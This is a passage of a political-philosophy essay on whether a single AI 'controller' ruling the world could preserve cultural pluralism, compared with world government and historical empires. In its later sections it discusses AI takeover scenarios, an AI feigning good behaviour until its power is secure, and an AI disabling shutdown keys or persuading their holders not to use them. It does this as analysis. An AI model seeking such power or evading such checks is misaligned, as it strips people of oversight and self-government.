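Walzer described another route to uniformity, which does not depend on loyalty. In a world federation, people who felt oppressed would appeal to global courts, which would enforce the same rights everywhere, and the member states would grow more alike. Walzer admitted that, as a democrat, he ought to have liked this more than he did, but he objected that the pressure would come mainly from the centre and not from people's own political efforts. An AI controller could hear every complaint and act on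 it within minutes, so it would make states alike much sooner. How alike they became would depend on how many rights it enforced, since a ban on killing would interfere with far fewer customs than a full code for schools, marriage and work.

Somin argues that any world government must override some of the world's diversity, since otherwise there would be no point in having one. But a minimal controller that only banned war would have an obvious point, and it would require few cultures to change much else.

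Walzer compared seven possible arrangements by how well they promote peace, distributive justice, cultural pluralism and individual freedom. The table lists them from most to least centralised.

| Arrangement | Main advantages | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Global state | Peace; power to redistribute wealth | Repression of groups; tyranny |
| Global empire | Peace; some cultural autonomy | The centre can cancel that autonomy; individuals lack rights |
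| Federation of states | Courts that protect individuals and minorities | Member states become alike; nowhere else to appeal |
| States with global organisations, civic associations and regional unions | Many agents can act for each value | Nobody is responsible for acting |
| States with global organisations and strong civic associations | Volunteers push states to cooperate | Associations react late and cannot end wars |
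| States with weak global organisations, as in 1999 | Fewer wars between states | Civil wars, massacres and inequality |
| Fully independent states | Sovereignty protects cultures that have it | War, conquest and oppression |

Walzer preferred the fourth arrangement, in the middle of the table, because each of the four values would have many defenders and a failure in one place could prompt action in another. He conceded that people might debate a massacre for too long before anyone stopped it.

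His preference also rested on a belief that the rulers a world state would require "don't exist", which was reasonable to say about human beings. This part of his case would fail if somebody built a benevolent controller and other people could tell that it was benevolent. His point about many defenders would still hold, because even a well-meaning controller can neglect something.

### Losing the outside

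Walzer noticed that citizens of a world federation would have nowhere else to go if their government failed them, whereas citizens of even a strong federal state like the United States can turn to international bodies or move abroad.

Bostrom listed several ways in which other states limit the damage when one state fails. Rivals may overtake it, or other states may invade or intervene. Some of its people may emigrate. Foreign science and technology may eventually reach it, and the example of more successful societies may inspire reform or revolution. None of this could happen to a singleton that had gone bad.

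A controller could let its regions compete with and copy one another, but this would correct only the regional governments' mistakes, not the controller's own.

A simple model shows how much the chance of recovery matters. Suppose a good government has a probability *a* of turning bad in any year, and a bad one has a probability *b* of recovering. In the long run, the government is bad for a fraction *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the time. If *a* is 1% and *b* is 4%, it is bad a fifth of the time. If losing outside help reduces *b* to 1%, it is bad half the time. If *b* is zero, it eventually turns bad and stays bad.

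An AI controller might reduce *b* even more than a human world government would. Human dictators die, and terror eased in the Soviet Union after Stalin's death and in China after Mao's. Somin cites the economist Bryan Caplan's fear that future dictators might extend their lives and screen their successors for loyalty. An AI need not age or have a successor.

Somin puts particular weight on emigration, which he calls voting with one's feet. One person's vote almost never decides an election, so most voters have little reason to learn about policy. But someone choosing where to live determines the outcome, and so has good reason to learn about the alternatives. He concedes that a world government might expand this choice by removing states' current barriers to migrants, although he notes that many governments also restrict movement inside their own borders.

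This is a large concession, because most people who want to move to a richer or freer country today cannot get permission. A controller that opened every border would give them far more choice than they have now. They would lose only the option of leaving the controller's rule, which would matter little while it governed well but a great deal if it began to govern badly.

### The case for a world government

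The existence of other countries often does little to protect people. In 1994, Rwanda had neighbours, foreign embassies and United Nations troops, and extremists still murdered most of the country's Tutsi in about a hundred days. Defenders of world government argue that minorities often need protection from sovereign states, and that a higher authority could provide it.

Luis Cabrera, a political theorist who has long defended a democratic world state, discusses India's Dalits, once known as untouchables. Dalit activists have taken their complaints to United Nations bodies, which can criticise India but cannot force it to act. Koenig-Archibugi's universal republic could enforce its laws, though it would share power with national and local governments. Even Walzer allowed that a federation might protect minorities well, since mistreated minorities in the United States commonly appeal to the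 central government.

This case is stronger for an AI controller than for a human world government. Walzer blamed the slow response to the wars in Yugoslavia on a lack of political will. An AI would not have to persuade voters to risk their soldiers' lives, so it might stop a massacre on the first day. Protecting a group's culture is more complicated, because somebody has to decide which groups count. Walzer pointed out that only groups that had their own states before a federation formed would be sure of a place in it. Groups without states would depend on the controller to recognise them.

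Tännsjö argues for a world government because he thinks independent states cannot solve the coordination problem of global warming. He once hoped it would develop gradually and democratically, but came to think there was too little time. He now proposes that the members of the UN Security Council seize power together, deal only with global warming and allow no state to secede. In a seminar abstract, he says that such a government would take away states' sovereignty but need not threaten their democracies.

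Tännsjö expects global democracy to follow because a world despotism would be unstable. It would need people to accept heavy burdens, so it would offer them elections to gain legitimacy. That might be true of fifteen ambassadors with no army of their own, but it would not be true of an AI that could enforce its decisions without anyone's help. His reason for expecting the despotism to be temporary therefore does not apply to an AI.

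The political scientist Alexander Wendt argues that a world state is inevitable. In his view, states struggle for recognition as individuals do, and increasingly destructive weapons make the struggle too dangerous to continue. As small powers such as North Korea acquire such weapons, great powers can no longer ignore their demands. Wendt expects this to lead to a common authority over organised violence, which he thinks will be stable because it recognises every person and group. It could leave culture, the economy and local politics to its members.

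A world state would not be good just because it was inevitable, and Wendt's prediction that it is inevitable is open to dispute. He drew on Daniel Deudney's work on nuclear weapons, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Deudney now favours a system of mutual restraint without an overarching government. Wendt's reasoning also does not support an AI controller. His world state has to recognise the weak because they have become dangerous, whereas a controller with a decisive lead could safely ignore them.

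| Objection | Does it apply to an AI controller? |
|---|---|
| Laws lose force over distance (Kant) | No |
| People stop taking part in remote politics (Fang's Kant) | Yes, and more strongly if the controller decides a lot |
| A ruler without rivals has less need of a free people (Kant) | More strongly |
| Nobody may force states into a union (Kleingeld's Kant) | Yes, unless states accept the controller freely |
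| Civil war would tear a world state apart (Rawls) | No, but despotism remains possible |
| Citizens need fellow citizens and other countries (Arendt) | More strongly for fellow citizens; doubtful for other countries |
| Governments serve their own interests (Waltz) | Not to a benevolent AI, but to people ruling through one |
| A world state needs a common political culture (Walzer) | Mostly no |
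| Enforcing the same rights makes societies alike (Walzer) | More strongly, if the controller enforces many rights |
| Nobody outside can correct it or take people in (Bostrom, Somin) | More strongly |

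## How did empires treat the cultures they ruled?

Walzer feared that a world state would threaten minority cultures, but he thought many empires had protected them. In *Five Regimes of Toleration*, a chapter of *On Toleration* (1997), he calls imperial rule "historically the most successful way of incorporating difference". He compares it with four other arrangements: the society of sovereign states, countries that two or three peoples run jointly, nation-states, and immigrant societies such as the United States. Empires are the nearest historical parallel to an AI controller ruling many cultures, although every empire had neighbours and none was especially benevolent.

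### Why an empire would leave its subjects alone

An emperor who wanted to change the customs of a conquered province needed judges, teachers and police, and soldiers in case people revolted. It was much cheaper to let a bishop, chief or council of elders keep order as before and send taxes to the capital. In Walzer's account, imperial officials seldom interfered with a community's internal life as long as it paid its taxes and kept the peace. This arrangement didn't require officials to approve of a community's customs or communities to like one another.

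Walzer thought imperial power did most for toleration when it was "distant, neutral, and overwhelming". His example is ancient Alexandria, where Greeks, Jews and Egyptians each made up about a third of the population. They seem to have lived together peacefully under the Ptolemaic kings. Roman officials later sometimes favoured the Greeks, and bloody conflicts followed. An AI controller might be more neutral than any Roman governor because it would not belong to any ethnic group, though it could still favour the culture that produced most of its training data.

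The Achaemenid kings of Persia, who ruled from Egypt to Central Asia between the sixth and fourth centuries BCE, mostly tolerated the cultures they ruled. After Cyrus took Babylon in 539 BCE, he claimed that the city's god, Marduk, had chosen him, and the Bible credits him with letting exiled Judeans go home and rebuild their temple. Persian officials did much of their business in Aramaic, which many of their subjects already used. But this toleration depended on obedience. After the Greek city of Miletus led a revolt, the Persians sacked it in 494 BCE and deported many of its people.

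### The Ottoman communities

In 1763, Voltaire praised the Ottoman sultan for governing people of many religions in peace. He claimed that Turkish history recorded no revolt started by any of these religious groups. The sociologist Karen Barkey quotes this claim in *Maintaining Empire*, a chapter of her book *Empire of Difference* (2008).

The Ottomans had practical reasons to tolerate other religions. Until about 1500, most of their subjects were Christians. *Political Legitimacy and Islam in the Ottoman Empire* (Barkey, 2016) explains that the early state expanded faster than it could find Muslims to run it, so the sultans needed Christians and offered them concessions, such as letting them keep their land. Some sultans may also have appreciated the variety. *Outline for a Discussion on Toleration* (Barkey, 2015) retells a story in which someone asked Süleyman the Magnificent whether to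 exterminate the empire's Jews. He pointed to a vase of flowers and said that each shape and colour added to the beauty of the others.

Before the nineteenth century, the Ottoman Empire had no uniform system for governing non-Muslims, only many local arrangements, often under laymen. Older histories say that Mehmed II set up a "millet system" after he conquered Constantinople in 1453, dividing non-Muslims into three religious communities, or *millets* (Greek Orthodox, Armenian and Jewish), each under a leader in the capital. Walzer largely follows this account. The historian Benjamin Braude points out in *Millet System* that it relies on chronicles from centuries later and that no Ottoman source from the time confirms it. The table shows roughly who decided what.

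| Matter | Who usually decided |
|---|---|
| Worship and education | The community |
| Marriage, divorce and inheritance | The community's courts, or a Muslim court if people went there instead |
| Land, crime and taxation | The sultan's officials and judges |

In return for protection, non-Muslims in the Ottoman Empire paid a poll tax, the *cizye*. They also paid higher customs duties. Braude (2014), in *Christians and Jews in the Ottoman Empire*, notes that taxes varied so much that nobody can say in general whether Muslims or non-Muslims bore the heavier burden. Christians could not ring church bells, hold public religious parades or build new churches, under rules that the Ottomans inherited from earlier Muslim states. Rulers applied these rules inconsistently. Christians also faced restrictions on their dress, on seeking converts and on marrying Muslims.

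Some policies were much harsher. The Ottoman state forced whole communities to move, including Jews from Salonica and Armenians from Ankara, whom it sent to repopulate Constantinople. Until the seventeenth century, its agents also took Christian boys, perhaps one in forty, mostly from Balkan villages. They converted them to Islam and trained them as soldiers and officials. A few rose to the highest offices, and some families seem to have welcomed the opportunity, while many grieved. A review of *Empire of Difference* in World History Connected quotes Barkey's description of the empire's non-Muslims as "separate, unequal, and protected".

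Dissenters had less protection than the communities they belonged to. Walzer writes that everyone had to belong to a community and had no right of conscience against it. According to Barkey, community leaders disciplined their own members partly to give the state no reason to intervene. Walzer thinks that in most empires, heretics and couples who married across religious lines often fled to the capital. But Braude reports that Christians and Jews regularly took even divorces and inheritance disputes to Muslim courts, so their leaders had less power over them than Walzer supposed. Those courts could help someone get a better settlement, but they did little for anyone who wanted to preach a new doctrine.

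In the Ottoman Empire, Muslims with unorthodox beliefs often fared worse than Christians. The sultans persecuted Shi'a groups, partly because they suspected them of siding with the Safavid rulers of Iran. Barkey argues that the Ottomans were also more likely to persecute people who did not fit their categories. A controller that protects a list of recognised cultures might make the same mistake with a new religion or way of life.

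### How the Ottoman arrangement broke down

In 1821, less than sixty years after Voltaire's remark, the Greeks revolted. Masayuki Ueno's *Purifying Istanbul* (2025) uses Ottoman archives to study the effect on Istanbul, where Christians made up over 40% of the population. It describes how some of the sultan's elite infantry asked in 1823 for the city's Orthodox Christians and Armenians to be expelled or massacred. Sultan Mahmud II refused, but agreed that he could trust none of the Orthodox.

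His government wanted to register non-Muslims and control their movements, but did not think its Muslim officials could tell them apart. So it relied on non-Muslim clergy to help keep population records and vouch for people who needed internal passports. In 1828, it had the Armenian patriarch list converts to Catholicism separately, then exiled those who would not return to the Armenian Church. They could come back only after the French ambassador intervened in 1830. Other communities later gained official representatives. Ueno concludes that this standardised system grew out of suspicion rather than tolerance.

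Foreign protection also made minorities look dangerous. Russia, France and Austria each claimed to defend some of the empire's Christians, and Braude notes that such claims were often the first step towards invasion. *Burying the Millet System* (Ueno, 2025) explains that from the middle of the century the government saw the clergy as a possible pretext for foreign intervention and tried to control them more tightly. Reforms in 1856 gave laymen more influence within their communities. The government hoped this would encourage loyalty to the empire, but many lay leaders began to think of their communities as future nations.

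Barkey writes that toleration collapsed into genocide. Despite centuries of coexistence, the Ottoman government began deporting and killing its Armenian subjects in 1915, and about a million of them died. Rivalry with other states had brought the Armenian Catholics home in 1830, but it later helped persuade Ottoman rulers that Armenians were a danger to the state.

### Toleration withdrawn in China and France

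The Manchu emperors of the Qing dynasty, who ruled China from 1644 to 1912, also used different institutions for different peoples. They governed Mongols largely through Mongol princes, supported Tibetan Buddhism and left much local authority in Xinjiang to Muslim headmen. But they forced Chinese men to wear their hair in the Manchu style on pain of death, and in the 1750s they destroyed the Dzungars, a rival Mongol people. In the south-west, the Qing replaced many hereditary native chiefs with appointed officials in the 1720s, once the state was strong enough to rule without them.

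French Protestants also lost their protection once the ruler had little to fear from them. Henry IV ended decades of religious war with the Edict of Nantes (1598), which let Protestants worship in certain places and hold public office. He called the edict perpetual and irrevocable, and let them keep garrisons in many towns. His son's government took those towns in the 1620s but left the Protestants' religious rights in place.

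Louis XIV then restricted these rights and lodged soldiers in Protestant homes to make families convert. In 1685 he revoked the edict, claiming it was useless because most Protestants had already converted. He banned their worship, ordered their churches demolished and gave pastors two weeks to leave. He forbade ordinary Protestants to leave, but well over 100,000 escaped to the Netherlands, England, Prussia and elsewhere. A single AI controller could break a promise in the same way, and nobody could escape to a country beyond its control.

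### How Latin and French spread

A culture can also disappear when nobody is trying to destroy it. The Romans never imposed a general ban on the languages of their western provinces, but Latin replaced most of them, including Gaulish and Iberian, over several centuries. Latin was the language of the army, the law and government, so ambitious families had reason to learn it. Tacitus wrote that when his father-in-law Agricola governed Britain, he had the sons of British chiefs educated, and people who had rejected Latin began to want to speak it well. Tacitus added that the Britons called this civilisation, although he saw it as part of their enslavement.

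Rome did not make all its subjects speak Latin. Greek survived in the east because it already had great prestige and Roman officials used it themselves. Basque survived in the west without these advantages.

Arabic spread in a similar way after the Muslim conquests of the seventh century. Braude explains that it became the language of administration in Egypt, Syria and Mesopotamia by the eighth century and the common language by the ninth. Coptic and Aramaic survived mainly in worship and in remote settlements. Arabic became the majority language there well before Islam became the majority religion, so religious conversion can't explain the change. Persian survived even though Persians converted sooner. Braude thinks this was partly because Persian administrators stayed in their posts and Persian had a strong tradition of epic poetry.

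The French state acted more deliberately. In *Peasants into Frenchmen* (1976), the historian Eugen Weber cites an official survey from 1863 which found that people spoke no French in more than a fifth of France's communes, its smallest units of local government. He argues that much of the countryside became French in language and outlook only between about 1870 and 1914. Free, compulsory schooling taught every child in French, and some teachers shamed pupils caught speaking Breton or Occitan. Conscription sent young men from different regions to live and train together. New roads and railways gave villagers more reason to deal with strangers.

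Weber's critics think he exaggerated how isolated the villages had been. The shift to French also took longer in some places than his dates suggest, since Breton still had around a million speakers in the 1950s. Many parents wanted their children to learn French because it would help them find work. A policy can therefore benefit each child and still end a language that their families would have liked to keep.

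Walzer sees a similar trade-off in nation-states generally. They give minority groups less room than empires did, but they treat members of those groups as citizens and so protect them better against their own communities.

### What endangers languages now

Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues studied 6,511 spoken languages, over 90% of the world's total, in *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity* (2021). They classed 37% as endangered, including some with no native speakers left. They then tested 51 possible predictors of endangerment, adjusting for the circumstances that related or neighbouring languages often share.

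Five factors consistently predicted how endangered a language was. Languages were more endangered if they had fewer native speakers, if other languages nearby were endangered, if the area had more roads, and if people in the country spent more years at school. Languages that bordered many others were less endangered. Bromham and colleagues conclude that contact with other languages is not usually a threat in itself, because people can speak several languages without giving up their own. They think roads endanger languages by connecting remote communities to towns, where commerce and government use a dominant language.

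These are correlations, and the best model explained only 34% of the variation in endangerment. The schooling figures were national averages, which may be a poor guide to a particular minority's schooling. The study also could not directly include past massacres or policies of punishing children for speaking their own language. Still, Weber's account of France gives some reason to think that roads and schools can cause languages to decline.

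Bromham and colleagues projected future losses from each language's number of speakers and the ages of the people who still spoke it. A language spoken only by adults will lose its last native speaker when they die, unless children start learning it again. They estimated that the rate of loss could triple within 40 years, and that over 1,500 languages could no longer be spoken by 2100. The projection assumes that nobody intervenes, but it also leaves out languages that are safe now and may decline later.

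Laws alone don't seem to protect languages much. Languages were no less endangered in countries with a policy of supporting minority languages in education. Bromham and colleagues suggest that such policies often go largely unimplemented, or use a child's first language only as a step towards the national one.

### An empire that needs nobody

An AI controller would have little need for the bishops and chiefs that empires relied on. It could speak every language, settle disputes itself and identify everyone without a priest to vouch for them. It would not need people's taxes or loyalty either, so it would lack the usual reasons empires had to tolerate their subjects' cultures.

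A controller would also lack a common reason for oppression, because it would have no foreign enemies for a minority to join. The Ottomans, by contrast, feared that Shi'a Muslims would help Iran and that Christians would help Russia. We therefore cannot tell from history whether a controller would be more tolerant than an empire, since that would depend much more on what the controller valued.

There is some evidence that states tolerate less cultural difference as they become more capable. Qing officials in south-west China removed native chiefs once they could govern without them, and the Ottoman and French governments both interfered more in local life as they grew stronger in the nineteenth century. But those two governments also faced nationalism and dangerous rivals, so we can't tell how much of the change was due to their greater power.

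Most imperial officials cared mainly about taxes and order, so they could ignore what happened inside a community. A benevolent controller would care about each person, which would give it a motive to interfere when, for example, a family kept a girl out of school.

If an AI controller sent a girl to school and built a road to her village, it might also weaken her language. It could reduce this risk by teaching her in that language and translating everything else she wanted to read. It would have to do more than today's states, which are on course to lose an average of about 19 languages a year for the rest of the century if Bromham and colleagues are right. A controller that lost ten a year would still be destroying part of human culture, but more slowly than two hundred independent governments.

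## Is diversity still pluralism if one controller permits it?

Empires usually tolerated their subjects' customs to save money and trouble. A benevolent controller might tolerate different customs on principle, and do it better. Bostrom pointed out that a singleton could contain a huge variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A good singleton might deliberately keep an "internal ecology" of different societies, so that people in a failing society could still see others doing well. If people hardly noticed the controller, they might feel as independent as people do now.

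Such a world could contain more variety than ours. The controller could protect small peoples that states now absorb, and give land to groups that have none. Bostrom added that a superintelligent singleton might increase its internal variety with evolutionary algorithms, which produce many variants and build on the successful ones. But his condition was that variety should help the singleton achieve its own goals, so people would be relying on those goals.

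### Many utopias under one authority

Robert Nozick described a similar arrangement in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought people differ too much for any one community to be best for all of them, and that nobody knows enough to design such a community. He therefore proposed a framework in which groups can start whatever communities they like, anyone may leave, and a community disappears if it cannot keep its members. One authority, the *minimal state*, protects everyone from force, theft and fraud, and enforces contracts.

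The communities may be much stricter than the framework. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) gives the example of a commune alongside a community with private property, and quotes Nozick's remark that perhaps no community would choose to be libertarian. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he later held that a society may enforce only one layer of ethics, a set of rights against certain kinds of treatment. A minimal controller could adopt the same limit.

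In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander imagined a wizard who reveals an unknown archipelago and gives a free galleon to any group large enough to start a colony. Religious conservatives start a colony with only wholesome films. People who want to lose weight create one where nobody may leave an open box of doughnuts in the doctors' lounge.

The wizard then helps set up a united government, UniGov. Its army stops communities from invading one another, and UniGov also prevents them from harming each other through pollution. If a community wants to avoid certain media, UniGov stops outsiders from broadcasting them there. Anyone who wants to leave a community can get a free ticket at a UniGov embassy, and UniGov destroys any city that tries to keep them. It also taxes people who move somewhere with excellent schools and leave once their children have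 grown up.

Each of these powers addresses a real problem, but together they go far beyond a ban on war. UniGov has to decide what counts as pollution, an unwanted broadcast or coercion. *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* reports a related objection from the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who thinks a minimal state would protect Nozick's framework poorly and prefers anarchy. The state's taxes might ruin communities that produce little surplus, and guaranteeing people's freedom to leave their communities would require it to make further decisions.

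An AI controller might not need taxes, but the problem with exit would remain. Suppose a commune owns everything in common and gives nothing to members who leave. A controller would have to decide whether the commune was exercising its freedom or trapping its members, and either decision would change which kinds of commune could exist.

Alexander also helps his case by assuming that his wizard does not want to rule and that his Archipelago has a "barbaric outside world". That outside world helps to explain why all the communities are so proud of belonging to the Archipelago. A controller of the whole world might also be reluctant to rule, but its subjects would have no outsiders to compare themselves with.

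### The kindly master

The political philosopher Philip Pettit raises the main objection to all this. He argues that freedom is *non-domination*, which means not being subject to another's unchecked power. Imagine a slave whose kind master never interferes with her, so she chooses her own work and friends and comes and goes as she likes. If freedom meant only that nobody interferes, she would be free, and Pettit thinks that is absurd.

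In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that someone interferes with your choice if they remove one of your options, replace it or misrepresent it. Someone dominates your choice if they have the power to do any of these things more or less at will. You may still get to choose as you wish, but only with their permission. In one of Pettit's examples, an employer could fire a worker for speaking about politics but lets her say what she likes at election time, which he thinks gives her latitude but not liberty.

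The kindly master closely resembles the minimal controller. If Pettit is right, people under a controller they cannot check are unfree, however well it treats them. Their diversity would then depend on the controller's permission, even if the controller never considered withdrawing it.

Pettit objects to power that its subjects cannot control, and an AI that could defeat all of humanity would have more such power than any slave-owner. His objection doesn't apply to every singleton. A democratic world republic could be one, and he thinks citizens can control a government well enough to stop it from dominating them. He requires only enough protection for people to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, not perfect security.

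Dickens (2026) makes a similar point about artificial superintelligence (ASI) in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*. If people still have civil liberties after someone builds ASI, he writes, "that will only be because the controllers of ASI allow us to have them". He notes that the most powerful person today has no extraordinary advantage over the tenth most powerful. A controller served by machines would not need soldiers, who can refuse to obey.

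The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks Pettit has misidentified what is wrong with slavery, and that the fundamental complaint is about being another person's inferior. According to Pettit, Kolodny holds that only natural persons can stand in this relation, so an AI ruling by itself could not make anyone its inferior, though people ruling through an AI could. This gives someone who agrees with Kolodny a reason to prefer an AI controller to a human one. Pettit's view gives no such reason, because it holds that an artificial agent can have power over people just as a human can.

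### How likely is interference?

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that the slave's lack of freedom has a simpler explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003), which Carter originally wrote, they hold that a person's freedom depends partly on how likely others are to stop her if she tries to act, and on which *combinations* of actions are open to her. A slave who must flatter her master to be left alone can refuse to flatter him, and she can visit her friends, but she may not be able to do both.

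Suppose a region would have a 20% chance of being conquered this century without a controller. A controller prevents conquest but has a 1% chance of overriding the region. If the two kinds of interference are equally bad, Carter and Kramer's account implies that the controller makes the region's people freer. On their account, people would still lose some freedom if, for example, the region would lose its own schools by campaigning for the controller's removal.

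Goldwater (2020) points out in *Freedom and Actual Interference* that Carter and Kramer's view has a drawback. It makes the connection between freedom and democracy a matter of fact rather than principle. People could in theory be freer under a dictatorship that reliably left them alone than under a democracy that often interfered.

Pettit answers that people should worry about interference in proportion to its probability, but should also worry about being under somebody's power, even if interference is very unlikely. He distinguishes an agent that can interfere now from one that might gain the power to do so. A peaceful neighbour that might one day be strong enough to conquer your country doesn't dominate you, but a controller does because it can already interfere.

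But if the controller were certain never to interfere, it is hard to see what the second concern would be about. Sean Ingham and Frank Lovett tried to explain it with a test that the Stanford Encyclopedia article describes. Where custom lets husbands control their wives, people treat a wife differently once they learn that her husband is kind. An employer might now offer her a job. In a liberal city like San Francisco, learning that a husband is kind changes nothing, because nobody expected him to control his wife. Ingham and Lovett conclude that the first husband dominates his wife and the second does not.

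On a controller's first day in power, proof of its benevolence would change almost everyone's plans, so by this test the controller would dominate them. After a thousand years of restraint, people might take its good behaviour for granted, and the same proof would change nothing. The test would then imply that the controller had stopped dominating people, although it had lost none of its power. This case supports critics who argue that the test measures whether interference is unlikely enough to ignore. Either domination fades as trust becomes justified, as Carter and Kramer's account suggests, or the controller's record is irrelevant to whether it dominates people.

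Goldwater defends a third view, on which a prison wall interferes with a prisoner even while he sits still, because it removes options he would otherwise have. A law likewise restricts people who never break it. On this view, a minimal controller would always be interfering with people by removing their option to found a truly independent state, however unlikely it was to use force. But Goldwater also thinks a law can increase freedom overall by preventing worse interference, and a ban on war might do that.

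A reliably restrained controller might therefore take very little from an individual. But Carter and Kramer's account leaves out whether countries would lose their self-government separately or all at once, which matters for pluralism. Suppose each of 200 independent countries has a 5% chance of losing its self-government this century. Now suppose instead that a controller has a 5% chance of proving less restrained than it seemed and taking over all 200. Each person faces the same risk in both worlds. But in the first, about ten countries would lose their self-government, and the others could shelter refugees and show what had gone wrong. In the second, all 200 could lose it together.

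Nobody could easily check the 5% either. A slave might learn to trust her master from long experience, but an AI with bad intentions would have a strong reason to behave well until its power was secure.

### Five tests

These arguments suggest five tests of how much independence people really have. The tests are applied below to a minimal controller, to today's states and to a *directing controller*, which decides which ways of life should exist and manages them.

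| Test | Minimal controller | Directing controller | Today's states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can groups arise that the ruler did not choose? | Yes, if they keep the background rules | Only with its approval | Yes in free countries, much less in dictatorships |
| Can they leave? | They can leave a region but not its rule | At most, they can move within its rule | People often can, if another state admits them; regions seldom can |
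| Can they change the rules? | Their own, but not the background rules | No | Often in democracies |
| Can they persuade the ruler? | Only if it listens | Only if it listens | Sometimes, and in democracies they can also vote it out |
| Can the ruler revoke its permission? | Yes, everywhere | Yes, everywhere | Often, but only in its own territory |

A new religious order might refuse all help from AI. A minimal controller would let its members found a monastery. A directing controller might do so too, but only after deciding that the order would make the world better. The difference would be clearer if the order were dull, badly run and similar to several others, because a controller collecting interesting cultures would have no reason to want it.

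A controller could also determine which groups form by choosing who exists. In *On the abolition of man*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. He could safely let them leave, vote and argue, since they would never want anything he disliked. Their society would pass most of the tests, even though he had decided in advance what groups could arise.

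States today often make it hard for whole communities to leave. Scotland held an independence referendum in 2014 with the British government's agreement, but Spain blocked Catalonia's attempt to secede in 2017. A minimal controller might let regions secede from one another much more freely. The monks might therefore find it easier to secede from their country than now, though they could never leave the controller.

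Under a minimal controller, communities could write their own rules but not repeal the ban on war. That limit would matter little to pacifist monks, but a great deal to a people who thought the controller defined war so broadly that the ban took away their right to defend themselves.

Persuasion is harder to test, because a controller might listen to every objection and have an answer ready. Under Pettit's *tough-luck test*, if a government decides to build a prison near your home, you should have good reason to think that fair procedures would have produced this decision anyway, without any ill will or indifference from the authorities. Pettit also requires that citizens share control of those procedures equally. An AI could publish its reasoning and let the monks check that it treated other people the same way, but this would satisfy only part of the test if the monks had no share in choosing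 the procedure.

A controller that could persuade anyone of anything might also talk the monks out of their faith. Carlsmith thinks it matters whether people understand an influence on their values, consent to it and are free to refuse it. He also thinks offering someone an argument is very different from altering their brain. But a controller could meet these conditions and still win every argument, so it might have to avoid arguing with the monks.

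A minimal controller could do as well as many existing states on the first four tests, and better than some, but it would do worse on the last. If a state bans the order, its members may find refuge abroad, as many French Protestants did, but if a controller banned it, they would have nowhere to go. So a minimal controller could allow a great deal of local independence, but it would still have ended pluralism, because it would have final authority over every group.

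### Could a controller bind itself?

Pettit argues that a state dominates its citizens unless it loses three powers. *Corralling power* keeps people inside its borders. *Discriminatory power* lets it single people out, and *discretionary power* lets it impose whatever general laws it likes. Citizens can limit these powers through a right to leave, independent courts, elections and protest.

An AI controller could plausibly give up much of its discriminatory power by publishing its rules and letting anyone check how it applied them. It would be harder for it to avoid corralling people, which means leaving them nowhere else to live. Everyone already has to live under some state, but Pettit attributes this to history and doesn't blame any existing state for it. A controller would have no such excuse, because its own power would be the cause.

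Any binding commitment also needs someone to enforce it. Suppose 200 regions each hold a key that can switch the controller off. If one key is enough, and each region independently has a 1% chance per year of using it out of panic or spite, the chance of a shutdown in a given year is 1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 87%. If a shutdown requires 150 keys, a rash one is much less likely, but a persecuted region with few allies cannot use its key to protect itself.

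Kolodny also worries that any group strong enough to check a state could itself dominate individuals. Pettit replies that a group may be able to carry out one plan together without being able to make new ones. Drivers cooperate to avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but this doesn't enable them to organise attacks on cyclists. Similarly, regions that could only switch the controller off could not direct it against anyone, though a shutdown would also end its protection of weak communities.

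If the keys worked, the regions would share final authority with the AI, as voters do with a government. The AI would then be one part of a larger political system, as it would under any commitment that others could enforce, and much of Pettit's objection would disappear. But if the AI could disable the keys or talk their holders out of using them, they would give no more protection than a promise.

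Its makers could instead give the AI values that would keep it from ever wanting to break its promise. That would make interference less likely, which is what matters most to Carter and Kramer. But it wouldn't satisfy Pettit, because people would still depend on the AI's will. Giving it such values could also make any mistake in the background rules permanent.

Dickens would rather prevent anyone from gaining such power. He thinks the world should stop developing dangerous AI, but he also describes a fallback plan in which everyone receives a personal AI assistant and developers then improve the technology in steps so small that the newest AI could not defeat all the previous ones combined. A company that kept the latest version for itself would risk a conflict it could not win. Dickens gives this plan perhaps a 1 to 10% chance of avoiding the problem of a developer who refuses to share.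 He says even this would need an international agreement, monitoring of computer chips and a way to shut down rule-breakers. Avoiding a controller might therefore require institutions with some of a minimal controller's powers, although many states could hold those powers jointly.

### Restraint and steering

If nobody can enforce a boundary against the strongest agent, the boundary depends on that agent's ethics. *Being nicer than Clippy*, an essay in Joe Carlsmith's series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI", examines what those ethics should be. Clippy is an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips and turns everything, including people, into them.

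Carlsmith points out that a simple utilitarian, who wants only to maximise pleasure, has a similar problem in theory. Human bodies produce pleasure inefficiently, so an all-powerful utilitarian might replace people with something better at it. A controller could therefore sincerely aim at the good and still leave no room for anyone else's way of life. Carlsmith thinks decent agents also need what he calls niceness, which includes giving some weight to what others want because they want it, and respecting boundaries around their lives and property.

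He imagines people who are kind, obey the law and spend their spare money on paperclips, which they stack in their gardens. A liberal society would leave them alone. He also thinks it plausible that someone who woke up in a peaceful civilization of paperclip-makers, which has little happiness but no suffering, should mostly leave it as it was, even if they had the power to change it. Preventing torture or genocide, however, could justify crossing a boundary.

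Unlike a master who grants permission as a favour, a controller with this outlook would think other people's harmless customs were none of its business. That attitude is better, and probably more reliable, but those customs would still depend on the controller keeping it, so Pettit's objection would stand.

Carlsmith doesn't think restraint is enough, however. He extends the example so that the paperclip-lovers work hard, trade fairly and gradually come to own most of the universe. Everyone else keeps a generous amount of space, but nearly all other resources become paperclips. He thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, though a very different wrong from killing people and taking what they have. He concludes that agents who care about love, joy and beauty need enough power to keep these things in the world, so some active steering is necessary.

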